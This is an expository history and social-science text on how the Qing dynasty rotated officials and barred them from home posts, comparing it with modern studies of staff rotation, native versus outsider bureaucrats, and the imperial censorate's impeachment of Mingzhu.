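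Jin suggested four labels for counties. *Chong* meant that a county was on a busy highway, *fan* that it had much complicated business, *pi* that it often fell behind on its taxes, and *nan* that its people were violent and prone to theft. A county could have from none to all four. The court introduced the system in 1732 and stopped using the lottery to choose magistrates for counties with three or four labels. Instead, the provincial governor proposed magistrates for these counties, normally men who already held a post elsewhere, and the Ministry of Personnel could object.

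This was an attempt to balance loyalty against competence. In routine counties the court accepted whatever ability the lottery produced, because the lottery made it hard for anyone to place his own men. In difficult counties it cared enough about ability to let the governor choose, even though he might choose his friends. Just after the conquest the Manchu rulers had put loyalty first, and a quarter of Shandong's magistrates were Manchus or men from Liaodong, in Manchuria. Jin's labels, by contrast, described the work, not the official's background.

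The governors sent more experienced men to the difficult counties. Koss traced the careers of the 107 magistrates who served in Shandong in 1800. Novices made up 20 percent of those in counties with all four labels and 32 percent in counties with three, but well over 60 percent in routine counties. The court also gave difficult counties more staff. At the end of the dynasty, 60 percent of counties with four labels across the empire had an assistant magistrate, compared with 5 percent of those with none. *The Long Shadow of History in China* argues that the system contributed to an important divergence in the quality of local government.

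The best evidence on whether choosing worked better than drawing lots comes from prefects, who each supervised several counties. Until 1736 they too got their posts by lottery. Then 114 of the 250 prefectures, those with three or four labels, switched to appointment by choice. The emperor made most of the choices himself, but left some to provincial leaders. Liu and Zhang used more than 9,000 appointments between 1644 and 1820 to compare how the two groups of prefectures changed after the reform. The table gives the changes relative to prefectures that stayed in the lottery, in percentage points:

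| Outcome | Emperor chose | Provincial leaders chose |
|---|---|---|
| Appointee had been a prefect before | +16.4 | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Appointee had a provincial or national degree | +6.5 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| Prefecture received disaster relief in a given year | +4.3 | +2.4 (not significant) |
| Appointee belonged to the same ethnic group as the man who chose him | +2.2 (not significant) | +8.0 |
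| Appointee incurred a sanction | +0.7 (not significant) | −0.8 (weak evidence) |

The emperor picked more experienced men, whose prefectures also had fewer urban riots. Provincial leaders seem to have favoured men of their own group and then treated them leniently, since the leaders themselves proposed sanctions. The contrast is clearest for experience. For degrees, the two estimates are almost equal, and the second may fall short of statistical significance only because it is based on fewer cases.

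The chosen prefectures were already more difficult, so they might simply have received more attention from Beijing after 1736, but Liu and Zhang found no sign that senior officials mentioned them more often in reports. *Discretion, talent allocation, and governance performance* (Liu and Zhang 2025), the published version of the study, adds a better test. Prefects who had once been chosen for a post also performed better after they were rotated to other prefectures, which suggests that the men themselves were better.

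Liu and Zhang attribute provincial leaders' weaker choices of subordinates partly to rotation. A governor who expected to leave in a few years had little stake in how a prefecture fared in the long run and more to gain from doing favours while he could, whereas the emperor expected to stay. Rotation protected the court from its governors, but it also made them less reliable at picking good subordinates.

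Guo Tai, who governed Shandong until 1782, sold posts. Chen Juecheng became magistrate of Pu County by paying 1,000 taels of silver in cash and giving another 1,000 to a middleman, who spent it on a jade plaque for Guo. Guo could sell the post because Pu had gone from no labels to three in the 1770s, which took it out of the lottery. When the Ministry of Personnel resisted his requests for more such counties, he got permission to upgrade a county if he downgraded another. He then upgraded rich counties along the Grand Canal and downgraded poorer ones on the coast. Koss links fifteen label changes to Guo's time in Shandong. Guo was sentenced to death, but many of the changes remained in place after he died.

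### How much the lottery decided

The lottery officially filled about three-quarters of magistrates' posts, but in practice it filled far fewer. Koss calculates from the ministry's records that the monthly lottery accounted for at most 33 percent of magistrate appointments in 1750, 22 percent in 1800 and 18 percent in 1850. In Shandong in 1800, 21 percent of magistrates had come through the lottery, and 27 percent had transferred into priority counties. The other 52 percent fitted neither procedure. Many had drawn lots only for a province, where they did odd jobs for the governor until he found them a county.

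By 1800, governors had a say in most appointments, including many in routine counties. Officials were still barred from serving in their home provinces, since governors could select men from other provinces as easily as they could be selected by lot. But the court lost the protection against patronage that had justified the lottery.

This complicates the largest study of magistrates' performance, which depends on random assignment. Liu and Zhang collected 9,984 appointments in eight provinces between 1736 and 1795 and focused on the 493 counties officially in the lottery. They compared periods when a county's magistrate held a provincial or national degree, as about 70 percent did, with periods when he had qualified through purchase, recommendation or his father's rank.

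When disaster struck the region, counties under degree-holding magistrates received relief at a rate 1.5 percentage points higher than the 5.5 percent for counties under other magistrates. Degree-holders also met their tax targets more often and finished criminal cases 0.6 months (5 percent) sooner, without having more of their judgments overturned. They were less likely to come from elite families or to have relatives among top officials, so in this respect the court did not have to trade competence against independence from powerful families.

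If governors filled many of these posts, they might have sent degree-holders to the easier counties. Liu and Zhang compared the counties assigned to the two kinds of magistrate on a dozen or so characteristics, including population, tax quota and distance from the provincial capital, and found no difference. Governors are therefore unlikely to have done this on a large scale, though they may have known things about a county that such measures don't capture.

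The study cannot show whether the avoidance rule itself did any good. Every magistrate in it was an outsider, so there are no native magistrates to compare them with.

### How long officials stayed

Magistrates nominally served three years, but illness, mourning for a parent, promotion and punishment cut some terms short, and other magistrates stayed longer. Chu and Saywell (1984), in *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty*, studied all 504 men who served as governor-general, the highest provincial office, usually with authority over two provinces. They also cite figures for lower posts.

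| Office | Evidence on tenure |
|---|---|
| County magistrate | 49 percent left within a year, more than a third of them for a higher post |
| Prefect | 46.7 percent left within a year |
| Governor-general | About three years in a post on average, and 5.2 years in all such posts combined |

Liu and Zhang's appointment records imply a longer average tenure for magistrates. If 622 counties had 9,984 appointments in sixty years, each got a new magistrate about every 3.7 years. The true interval was probably shorter, because local histories tend to leave some magistrates out. Koss puts the average below three and a half years.

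An average of this kind conceals wide variation. *Organizational Demography of the Qing Civil Service, 1830–1911* (Campbell and Gao 2023) follows whole careers in a service of about 13,000 officials. Many left in their first year, but after that the departure rate was low and stable. Most officials therefore served only briefly, but those in office at any given time were fairly experienced, because those who stayed past the first year tended to serve for so long. One long-serving official, Wang Daoheng, was seventy in 1800 and had by then served in Shandong for forty-three years and governed about a dozen of its counties.

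Rotation had kept Wang from settling in any one county, and the avoidance rule had barred him from serving in his home province. But after four decades he must have known Shandong better than the successive governors he served under. Koss describes such men as the governor's own experts, available to be sent wherever there was trouble.

### Strangers and their clerks

A new magistrate had perhaps three years to get to know a county he had never seen. Ma Qipeng was fairly lucky, because people in both Shaanxi and Shandong spoke forms of Mandarin. If he had been assigned to a county in Fujian or Guangdong, he would have needed an interpreter in court.

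A new magistrate would have found clerks and runners already in place. The clerks kept the tax registers and drafted documents, and the runners served summonses and made arrests. They were usually local people, and they stayed when the magistrate left. Magistrates also brought private secretaries, whom they hired and paid themselves, to advise on law and taxation. These secretaries held no official post and did not go through the lottery. A secretary could check the clerks' figures, which made him something like the magistrate's own monitor, but the magistrate then had to rely on the secretary's honesty.

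The avoidance rule did not apply to all officials. Brown (2025), in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up*, studies the yin-yang officers, diviners whom the government employed to choose auspicious dates, supervise local fortune-tellers and help with tasks such as examinations and forensic investigations. Together with medical and religious specialists, they held between a quarter and a third of the official positions in county and prefectural offices. They were exempt from the rule and knew the local dialect, customs and rivalries. Low-ranking officials like them often stayed longer than the magistrate. Koss includes the heads of the yin-yang schools among subordinate officials who moved from county to county. That fits assistant magistrates well, but Brown's account is more convincing for the diviners, because the regulations had officials select them from their own localities.

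Yin-yang officers received no salary and lived mainly on fees. In 1903 an official in Sichuan reported that they were extorting more than ten times the legal amount from the diviners under them. According to Brown, local gentry liked having the post filled because its holder could speak for their interests inside the government. This was capture by local interests, though the officer had far less power than a magistrate.

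How badly a magistrate suffered from such people depended partly on his own ability. Liu and Zhang found fewer misconduct records for lower officials who served under degree-holders, and suggest that these magistrates supervised them better. Cover-ups could also explain the difference, but the degree-holders got better results in taxation and relief, so better supervision is the likelier explanation. But even an able magistrate from outside the area had to rely on local people to learn which landowners were hiding fields from the tax collector, and those landowners often paid the people who could tell him.

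The avoidance rule probably reduced local influence over magistrates. A man with no cousins in the county had fewer reasons to favour anyone there, and he would soon leave. Local interests seem instead to have exerted much of their influence through the clerks and local specialists under the magistrates. Some magistrates also seem to have become beholden to their superiors, since one who owed his post to a governor had reason to please him.

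A clerk in the pay of a local family could falsify a tax register or lose a lawsuit's papers, but he could not bring a county over to a rebel as easily as its magistrate could. The rule therefore protected the emperor better against betrayal but led to more petty graft, much of it paid by villagers rather than the treasury.

### The price of an empire without warlords

Defenders of the system can reply that rotation and avoidance were necessary to hold a huge empire together, even though officials served briefly and knew little about the places they governed. Otherwise, they would argue, governors would have come to rule their provinces independently.

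The careers of governors-general give this reply some support. They had authority over soldiers, courts and taxes across territories as large as a European kingdom. Chu and Saywell found that 27 percent of their tenures ended in demotion or dismissal. Since the average tenure was about three years, the risk was roughly 9 percent a year, and most of those removed never returned to a comparable rank. Few twentieth-century rulers could have removed their most powerful subordinates so often without fearing a revolt.

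Unfamiliarity with a province was only one of the court's safeguards. Many governors-general already knew a province they oversaw, since in 26 percent of cases they had earlier been its governor. The Qing also gave governors and governors-general overlapping duties so that each could check the other, like the two lieutenants in Egorov and Sonin's model. Censors and Manchu garrisons helped too, so it is difficult to say how much of the governors' obedience came from rotation.

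After the Qing conquest, three Chinese generals who had fought for the Manchus received large domains in the south. They ruled these with their own armies and, unlike regularly rotated officials, did not have to leave after three years. When the Kangxi emperor moved to end this arrangement in 1673, Wu Sangui, the most powerful of the three, rebelled, and the war lasted eight years. Officials whom the court moved regularly did nothing on that scale, but Wu's long stay in Yunnan was not the only difference, since ordinary governors had no armies of their own. His revolt does suggest that rotation has to start early, because an order to move may provoke a man who has already built a base to rebel, much as political officers provoked Nkrumah's army.

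The rules came under most strain in the 1850s, when the Taiping rebels overran much of southern China. The court let Zeng Guofan, a senior official, raise an army in his home province of Hunan because it needed someone the local gentry would trust with their money and sons. This went against the purpose of avoidance, but in an emergency the rulers gave up some safety for competence. After defeating the rebels, Zeng disbanded most of his army. Xi (2018) finds a similar pattern across the dynasty. The Qing normally favoured Manchus for promotion towards the top, but armed conflict in a province pushed them towards Han Chinese elites.

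Zeng's loyalty suggests that a powerful man with local roots will not always turn on his ruler. The warlords who divided China after 1916 were mostly army commanders, and many had risen in the new armies that the dynasty created in its last years. Control over soldiers seems to have mattered more than a governor's place of birth or years in office, though long service in one region helped commanders gain that control.

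The argument about warlords is also much weaker for magistrates than for governors-general. A magistrate with a few dozen runners and 100,000 farmers was too weak to found a kingdom. Gu Yanwu, who had complained about the lottery, proposed that magistrates should come from the surrounding region and that those who governed well should keep their posts for life. The Qing never tried this. If they had done so in even a few counties, historians could compare how local magistrates and outsiders governed.

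## What later studies of rotation and outside postings found

India's elite civil service posts some officers to their home states and most to other states, a mix the Qing never tried. All of the officers change jobs often, so researchers can compare natives with outsiders who work under the same rules. Modern studies can also separate the effects of outside postings from those of frequent moves, which the Qing rules combined. However, these studies mostly measure bribes, schools and tax receipts rather than betrayal, which emperors feared most.

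### Bribing a stranger

A firm that bribes an official has to trust her, because no court will enforce the deal. If the two expect to meet again, she has a reason to keep her side of it, and rotating her to another post removes that reason. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive calling for regular rotation of staff in posts prone to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the argument for rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn.

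Fifty-four people, mostly students, played the roles of firms and officials for thirty rounds. In each round, a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, a play currency, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then made either an honest decision or a dishonest one, which favoured the firm but cost each of the sixteen other players 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both parties would lose all their earnings. Abbink avoided mentioning bribery in the instructions.

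A bribe of 6 talers shows why trust matters. The firm's figures include a fee of 2 talers for making an offer:

| What happens in the round | Firm earns | Official earns |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 |
| Bribe of 6, crooked decision | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 |

The firm and the official both gain when she takes a bribe and favors the firm, but she gains most by taking the bribe and deciding honestly. If they will never meet again, a self-interested official does that, and a firm that expects it offers nothing. But an official who meets the same firm every round may give up 6 talers now by favoring it, so that it keeps bribing her.

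The average bribe offered was 1.65 talers when partners changed randomly every round, 44 percent less than the 2.93 talers in an earlier experiment with fixed pairs. Crooked decisions fell from 43 to 14 percent of rounds. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to do what the firm wanted. Some bribery remained, as Abbink had thought possible. He pointed out that bribes have influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, although a city and a committee member do not normally deal with each other again.

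The fixed pairs had played in separate, earlier sessions, so participants were not randomly assigned to face strangers or a regular partner. The software was the same, though, and the instructions differed only in the paragraph on matching. A bigger problem is that no ministry can rotate its staff as thoroughly as Abbink did. The computer drew partners from groups of only three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official about every third round, but neither knew it, whereas a real firm would recognise the official.

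In later experiments, rotation made officials less reliable partners in corruption, but the results differed on whether firms bribed less. Bühren, in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that Chinese and German officials returned fewer favours when they dealt with strangers. The German firms anticipated this and bribed less. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

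All of these experiments paired one firm with one official, but real bargains can outlast the person who made them. Customs services are among the organisations that rotate staff between offices to prevent corruption. Corruption costs some developing countries 30 percent or more of their customs revenue, according to estimates cited by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. If everyone at a border post shares the takings, colleagues will explain the arrangement to a new inspector, so traders do not need to know him. The Qing had the same problem with clerks who stayed when the magistrate left.

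### More outsiders, but no more punishment

The Chinese Communist Party has kept the imperial practice of sending officials to govern provinces other than their own. Each province has a standing committee of ten to fifteen leaders. By 2011, about half of these leaders were outsiders, meaning they had spent more of their careers elsewhere than in the province before joining the committee.

Zeng (2017), in *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement*, used records from 31 provinces between 1998 and 2013 and found that the share of outsiders in a province had no significant effect on the number of senior officials whom the party disciplined or the number whom state prosecutors investigated. Outsiders do have some reason to pursue corrupt officials, because they have no part in existing schemes, may be on their way to a higher post, and will not be blamed for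 what happened before they arrived.

This null result is more informative than many because it makes a large increase in enforcement unlikely. Outsiders made up about 20 percent of Shanghai's committee on average, and about 62 percent of Hainan's. By a rough calculation from Zeng's figures, a move from 20 to 60 percent would change the number of officials disciplined by between a fall of 1 and a rise of 0.3 per 10,000 public employees, when the average was 4.5. Punishments rose in years when the party leadership in Beijing gave corruption more attention, which suggests that provincial leaders, native or not, had little say in how many officials were punished.

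Zeng did not measure how often officials moved, so the study is about outsiders rather than rotation. Zeng also counted punishments, not corruption itself. If outsiders deterred officials from taking bribes, their provinces might have had fewer people to punish. Zeng allowed for this with indirect signs of corruption, such as the importance of land sales to the local economy, but these are crude.

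### What short stays cost

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS), a corps of a few thousand officers who hold most of the senior posts in India's central and state governments, provides a better test of frequent moves. In *Traveling Agents* (2012), Lakshmi Iyer and Anandi Mani studied the careers of 2,800 IAS officers between 1980 and 2004. An average posting lasted sixteen months, and only 56 percent of district officers stayed longer than a year, according to the summary of their findings in Bhavnani and Lee's *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (2017).

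Iyer and Mani found that transfers had no effect on the provision of public goods, which include schools and clinics, though many Indian officers and journalists complain that such short stays ruin public services. This may mean that an experienced administrator can take over a district quickly, or that the permanent staff keep services running. But turnover was high almost everywhere, so there may have been too few stable districts to show what longer stays would achieve. Counting schools and clinics would also miss much of what a new officer does badly, such as settling a land dispute whose history he does not know.

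### Natives and outsiders in India

An IAS recruit joins the service of one state for life, and up to a third of each state's officers may be natives. Since natives and outsiders both change jobs within the state, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of serving at home. Two teams have made this comparison and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

In *Organization of the State*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020) asked 831 people who knew senior officials' work, including politicians, journalists, business leaders and other civil servants, to rate officers from 1 to 5. They collected 84,379 ratings of 1,472 officers in fourteen large states. Natives and outsiders had similar scores for effectiveness, but the comparison is biased in the natives' favour, because almost every recruit asks for his home state and those with better examination results are more likely to get it.

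To correct for this, Xu and colleagues used a feature of the assignment rules. Recruits compete for a home posting only with others from the same state, official caste category and entry year. A recruit with no such rival is almost certain to be posted home if there is a vacancy. Being the only candidate raised the chance of a home posting by 23 percentage points, and whether a recruit was the only candidate depended on who else had passed the examination that year, not on the recruit's own ability.

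By this method, serving at home lowered an officer's effectiveness score by 0.28 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. That is about half the average gap between officers who have been suspended and those who have not. Natives also scored lower for honesty, resistance to improper political pressure and concern for the poor. The harm was concentrated in more corrupt states, where natives were also more likely to be suspended. In less corrupt states, natives did as well as outsiders or slightly better.

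Bhavnani and Lee tested whether high schools spread to more villages between the 1991 and 2001 censuses in districts where a larger share of IAS officers were natives of the state. Senior officers can lobby for a district, so the researchers relied on new recruits, whom state governments often assign by alphabetical order or serial number. Raising the share of natives by 27 percentage points increased the proportion of villages with a high school by 0.6 points, from an average of 13 percent. In a typical district this meant about eight extra schools in a decade. The share of natives had no significant effect on telephone access, which district officers did not control.

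This benefit appeared only in districts with higher literacy and in states with higher newspaper circulation. Bhavnani and Lee explain that voters there could learn what an officer was doing and complain to politicians, who could have him transferred. Elsewhere, native officers had no measurable effect.

| | Xu and colleagues | Bhavnani and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | All career stages from eight years of service | Officers in district posts, mostly early in their careers |
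| Outcome | Ratings by people who knew their work; suspensions | Share of villages with a high school |
| Period | Ratings from 2012–13; careers tracked to 2019 | 1981–2001 |
| Average effect of natives | Lower ratings | More schools |
| Where the effect appears | States with more corruption | Districts with more literacy and newspapers |

The two results can be reconciled. Xu and colleagues point out that Bhavnani and Lee covered only junior officers in the districts. In Xu and colleagues' own data, the gap between natives and outsiders in corrupt states was widest among the most senior officers, who run state departments and deal with ministers and large businesses. A young officer in a rural district has fewer favours to sell and may still want to impress people at home.

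The studies also measure different outcomes. An officer who builds a school and takes a cut from the contractor would look good in the census and bad to a journalist who knew about the cut. Suspensions are a biased measure too, because native officers are more likely to have local political enemies, who may get them suspended for reasons unrelated to their work.

Both teams agree that local ties do more harm, or less good, where nobody holds officials to account. But the states with high corruption are not exactly the same as those with low literacy. Uttar Pradesh is poor and has low literacy, yet Xu and colleagues found no harm there from officers serving in their home state. Neither study tests the Qing rule at the level that mattered most to a magistrate, because an Indian officer can serve in his home state and still be hundreds of kilometres from his family. An officer in charge of his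 own village's land records might behave much worse than these averages suggest.

### Moves that reward loyalty

A fixed term moves every official regardless of what the ruler thinks of him. Many modern rulers have instead chosen whom to move and where. In Kenya in the 1990s, President Daniel arap Moi had to win elections after years of one-party rule, and he depended on local security officers to pressure voters. An officer who expected to lose nothing if Moi lost had little reason to do this. Using records of 8,000 appointments, Hassan (2017) found in *The Strategic Shuffle* that Moi sent officers from his own ethnic group to swing areas and kept officers from the opposition's ethnic groups away from them.

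Moi treated shared ethnicity as evidence of loyalty and sent officers who shared his where he needed them most, whereas the Qing rules treated an official's social ties as a danger. Unlike a lottery or a fixed term, his method required him to guess correctly who was loyal. It also put loyalty to the president above obedience to the law, since he wanted loyal officers to intimidate voters, among other things.

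Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia until 1974, was known for constantly reshuffling his ministers and governors. The political scientist Josef Woldense has studied this practice, which kept senior men from staying in a ministry or province long enough to build a power base there. The soldiers who overthrew the emperor were mostly junior officers and men from the ranks, whom he had no reason to reshuffle. As with Putin and Wagner, precautions against one group left the ruler vulnerable to another. The coup is a single case, though, and does not show that reshuffling failed to control the ministers and governors.

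India's elected politicians also use transfers to control officials. They cannot easily dismiss an IAS officer or cut his pay, but they can move him to a post with little influence or a town where he does not want to live. In Iyer and Mani's theory, politicians who want control will not always give important jobs to the most skilled officers. Some junior officers also put less effort into becoming good at the work, because they see that loyalty to a particular politician can advance a career as well as skill can.

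The second drawback makes the tradeoff between loyalty and competence worse over time. A ruler who promotes loyal but mediocre people for twenty years may have fewer competent people to choose from, because young officers who could have become competent learned whom to please instead.

### Letting the best performers choose

A government can encourage good work by making transfers depend on results. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) tested this in *Making Moves Matter* with the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan. Each inspector there assesses and collects the tax on a "circle" of 2,000 to 10,000 properties, which gives him many chances to take a bribe for overlooking a building.

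According to J-PAL's *Incentivizing Property Tax Inspectors through Performance-Based Postings in Pakistan*, the department normally moved about a third of inspectors each year, by a process that few understood. For the experiment, the researchers divided the circles in each metropolitan area into groups of about ten and chose some groups at random. The department told inspectors in these groups that it would rank them at the end of the year by the improvement in their tax revenue or assessments. The top inspector would choose any circle in the group, the second would choose from those left, and so on. An inspector had no reason to disguise his preferences, since he would get the circle he liked most among those still available.

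In the first year, revenue in these groups grew 41 percent faster than in the comparison groups, where it grew by 11.7 percent. Among inspectors who joined the scheme in the second year, revenue grew 30 percent faster than a comparison rate of 30.9 percent. These gains came before anyone had moved, so they reflect the promise of a better posting rather than the effect of changing inspectors.

The promise worked best on inspectors who stood to gain from working harder. An inspector who wanted a circle that nobody else liked would get it without trying, and one who expected to finish far ahead of or far behind his colleagues also had little reason to make an extra effort. Khan and colleagues had asked inspectors for their preferences in advance and used them to predict who would respond most, and those inspectors did increase revenue more.

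An earlier experiment in the same department had paid inspectors a share of what they collected. J-PAL reports that this almost doubled their wages, while the postings scheme achieved about three-quarters of the revenue gain at no extra cost to the government. But taxpayers may have provided some of the inspectors' reward through bribes. The best performers tended to choose larger circles, and circles differ in their opportunities for corruption as well as in their work. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that such a scheme can get better work now by offering the prospect of illicit income later.

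Two years under the scheme raised revenue no more than one year did. Inspectors may have learned which colleagues they could not outperform, or resented having to compete again to keep a circle they had just won. J-PAL adds that an inspector in a new circle may not know which properties are missing from the tax rolls. This is indirect evidence that moving officials every year wastes knowledge, and it is some of the best available because inspectors were selected at random to enter the scheme again.

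The scheme would be harder to use where the ruler worries mainly about loyalty, because he cannot measure it as he can tax receipts. Letting inspectors choose their postings also weakens the protection that rotation gives, because a successful inspector can stay among his friends. About 53 percent of the inspectors in Punjab wanted to keep their current circle.

### When moving officials helped

Rotation helped most when a corrupt bargain depended on one official keeping her word. It should help less where her colleagues stay behind and can keep the bargain for her. There, a government would have to move the whole team, which would leave nobody who knew the files.

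Moving an official can also expose his past misconduct, if his successor is willing to report it. Zeng cites Herbert Kaufman's 1967 study of American forest rangers, which observed that a ranger could hide his failings from his superiors but not from the man who took over his district, who reported them to avoid being blamed himself. The successor would have had less reason to report them if he had planned to continue the same scheme, or expected to leave in sixteen months and pass the problem on.

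Why officials are moved matters at least as much as how often. In Punjab, the department announced a measurable standard in advance, and revenue rose. In Kenya, the president moved officers to win elections, and voters were worse off when he succeeded. A published rule limits favouritism of this kind, but an official who can alter the classifications can get around it, as Guo Tai did in Shandong.

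The Indian studies suggest that posting officials away from home helps most where corruption is common and least where newspapers and voters can punish a bad official. Rulers without a free press or competitive elections therefore have more reason to send outsiders, as the Qing did, but they also have fewer ways to find out how those outsiders behave.

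## The Chinese censorate and the emperor's other channels

Rotation and avoidance made a magistrate a stranger in his county, but the emperor still needed to know what he was doing there. The emperor used the censorate for this. Its members could accuse any official and criticise policy, and it lasted, in various forms, for more than two thousand years. The historian Charles Hucker, in *The Traditional Chinese Censorate and the New Peking Regime* (1951), called it a "durable solution" to the problem of control in government, at least in its own setting. Emperors were less satisfied with it, and the Ming emperors also relied on eunuchs for information, and the Qing emperors on secret letters from their officials.

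### Junior officials who could accuse ministers

The censorate stood outside the six ministries that ran the central government, and its members wrote directly to the emperor. *Heard on the Wind* (Guy, 2021) describes how the Qing organised it. Two censors-in-chief and four assistants led it, and Manchus held half of these posts. One branch watched officials in the capital, with a group of censors for each ministry. The other had forty-four investigating censors, whose titles named a region but who could take up a case anywhere in the empire.

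The Ming had about 110 investigating censors. According to Hucker's article, a second censorate at Nanjing, the auxiliary capital, nominally had thirty more, who watched only that city and its surroundings. Each year some Ming censors toured the provinces as regional inspectors, checking files and prisons and hearing complaints. They could punish minor officials on the spot but had to refer senior ones to the emperor. The Qing ended these tours in 1661, and its censors then depended heavily on what they heard in Beijing.

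Censors had two duties, impeachment (accusing officials of misconduct) and remonstrance (criticising policy, including the emperor's own decisions). Different officials performed these duties for much of Chinese history, but by the Ming and Qing the same men did both.

The first Ming emperor abolished the censorate's top posts in 1380, after accusing his chief minister of plotting against him. He restored the posts within a few years, but each investigating censor still answered individually to the emperor for his accusations. In principle, a corrupt censor-in-chief could therefore harass a censor but not stop him from writing to the emperor.

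These men were junior officials. A Ming investigating censor held the seventh of nine ranks, the same as a county magistrate. By the 1680s the post carried the fourth rank, according to Guy's later book, *Three Impeachments* (2024), but that was still well below a minister. Hucker argues that rulers preferred junior men because they expected officials to grow attached to their positions as they rose, and so become more willing to compromise. A junior censor also had no troops, treasury or large following, so he could not easily use what he knew to seize power. A successful accusation could do far more for his career than for a minister's.

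The same features made a censor easy to punish. Nobody was a censor for life, so a man might later serve under someone he had accused. Guy stresses that no law protected censors from accusations like those they made against others. Emperors dismissed censors even though they thought it bad form.

The office attracted some people willing to take this risk. Hucker concluded that censors were "neither representatives of the imperial will, nor representatives of the majority will", but guardians of the Confucian tradition of government. In the earlier model of monitoring chains, supervision collapsed if everyone cared only about rewards and punishments. The censorate, however, recruited men who had spent their youth studying books that praised ministers for telling kings the truth. Recruiting such men helped the emperor when they denounced a thieving governor, but they also denounced the emperor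 himself, which he welcomed less.

### From rumour to punishment

The Qing law code forbade censors to investigate on their own authority. A censor in Beijing who heard that a distant governor was selling posts would write a sealed memorial, a formal letter to the throne, asking for an imperial order. Depending on how serious he judged the matter to be, the emperor could ask officials to examine it and advise him, to recommend a punishment, or to recommend a severe one.

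In a serious case, the emperor appointed a committee, often of three, to travel to the province and establish the facts. If their report convinced him, he sent the case to the Ministry of Punishments for criminal penalties or to the Ministry of Personnel for a fine, demotion or dismissal. The ministry recommended a penalty, but the emperor made the decision and often reduced it as a mark of favour.

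Because the censor who made an accusation did not investigate it, he could not extort money by threatening to find evidence, though he could still threaten to accuse. For the same reason, he usually had little evidence when he wrote. Neither party to a bribe was likely to confess, so an emperor who insisted on proof would hear of few bribes. If he accepted rumours, he would hear of more but would also receive false accusations.

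The Chinese term for such rumours was *fengwen*, things heard on the wind. In 1679 ministers explained to the Kangxi emperor that a censor could bring a charge based on hearsay and faced no penalty if it was true, but could be impeached if it was false. The emperor had just purged Songgotu, his leading grand secretary, and probably wanted to stop a rush of accusations against Songgotu's followers. He issued an edict complaining that censors used hearsay to pursue private interests. Eight years later, when he wanted accusations, he took the opposite view.

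### How Guo Xiu chose his targets

Guo Xiu was a magistrate near Suzhou when the provincial governor, Tang Bin, recommended him for promotion. In December 1686 he and thirty-five other officials sat an examination for posts as censors or regional administrators. He does not seem to have come in the top twenty, but one of the grand secretaries put him on the list because of Tang's recommendation. The following spring he became a censor, and his first task was to inspect granaries.

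By then the most powerful man at court was Mingzhu, a Manchu grand secretary who had managed supplies during the war against Wu Sangui. He had great influence over appointments, and people suspected him of selling it. He supported Jin Fu, who directed the most expensive project of the reign, the works that kept the Yellow River in its bed and the Grand Canal open. Jin wanted to pay for it partly through agricultural colonies on what he called reclaimed land, but local landowners said the land was theirs.

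In the summer of 1687, during a drought, the emperor asked his officials to tell him what was wrong with the government. Most assured him that all was well. Dong Hanchen, an official at the observatory, wrote that the court should listen more to people of lower rank. Mingzhu replied that the emperor already heard his senior counsellors every day, so the channels had never been closed. The emperor was not convinced. That autumn, on his first day back in Beijing, he announced that censors could again make accusations from hearsay. Mingzhu warned that this would bring back the factional fighting of the late Ming, and the emperor answered "Noted".

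The edict showed censors that the emperor wanted to hear accusations, apparently including ones Mingzhu would not like, although the law had not changed and a censor still risked punishment if he was wrong. Within weeks another censor, Chen Zizhi, accused the governor of Huguang of extortion and asked the emperor to punish whoever had recommended him. The emperor praised Chen and ordered his promotion at the first opportunity.

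Guo submitted his first impeachment, against Jin Fu, on 24 February 1688. The emperor had already expressed doubts about the colonies, and Jin had obstructed dredging that the emperor wanted. Even so, Guo was careful. *Three Impeachments* notes that this memorial was little more than half as long as his later ones and gave no specific examples of wrongdoing. The emperor said that the colonies would profit courtiers, then asked Guo whether his memorial mentioned any court officials who interfered in river matters. Guo said it did not.

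About ten days later he accused Mingzhu of altering an imperial order so that it no longer punished those who had recommended the governor of Huguang, of taking bribes for provincial posts, and of taking a share of the river funds. He also said that after each morning's audience, Mingzhu told waiting officials what the emperor had said and took the credit for any decision they liked.

Guo also charged that Mingzhu had gained control of the censorate. Mingzhu's ally Foron had been one of its chiefs. According to Guo, Mingzhu and a colleague, Yu Guozhu, took bribes for assigning censors to investigations, and censors had to show Mingzhu their memorials before submitting them. Guy cannot verify these charges but finds a good deal of evidence for them. If they were true, most of the men whose job was to report Mingzhu owed him their posts or were afraid of him. The emperor got a report only because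 one recent arrival had a different patron and was willing to use his right to write directly to the throne.

As a junior official, Guo could not have seen the bribes himself. Guy suggests that one of his sources was Yu Chenglong, an official who had quarrelled with Jin over the dredging. Guo may also have had a grudge. In one later anecdote, he tells Tang Bin that he had been corrupt because he had to bribe Tang's predecessor as governor, who seems to have been Yu Guozhu. The story may be invented, but it illustrates a difficulty with hearsay, since the people who know most about a corrupt official have often paid him, lost to him or worked for him.

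A contemporary courtier claimed that the emperor had drafted the charges himself. Guy thinks this unlikely, because an emperor sure of Mingzhu's guilt could simply have dismissed him. According to one story, the emperor heard privately about Mingzhu's corruption and asked his calligraphy tutor, Gao Shiqi, why nobody had told him before, and Gao answered, "Who wants to die?"

### What the emperor did with the accusations

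The emperor issued a long edict about corruption and slack officials, dismissed four of the five serving grand secretaries, and sent Mingzhu back to the imperial bodyguard, but did not have him investigated. *Three Impeachments* points out that an inquiry would have cast doubt on everyone who owed his job to Mingzhu. A few days later the emperor told the court that he made all appointments himself, and that only about half of the men whom senior counsellors recommended got posts.

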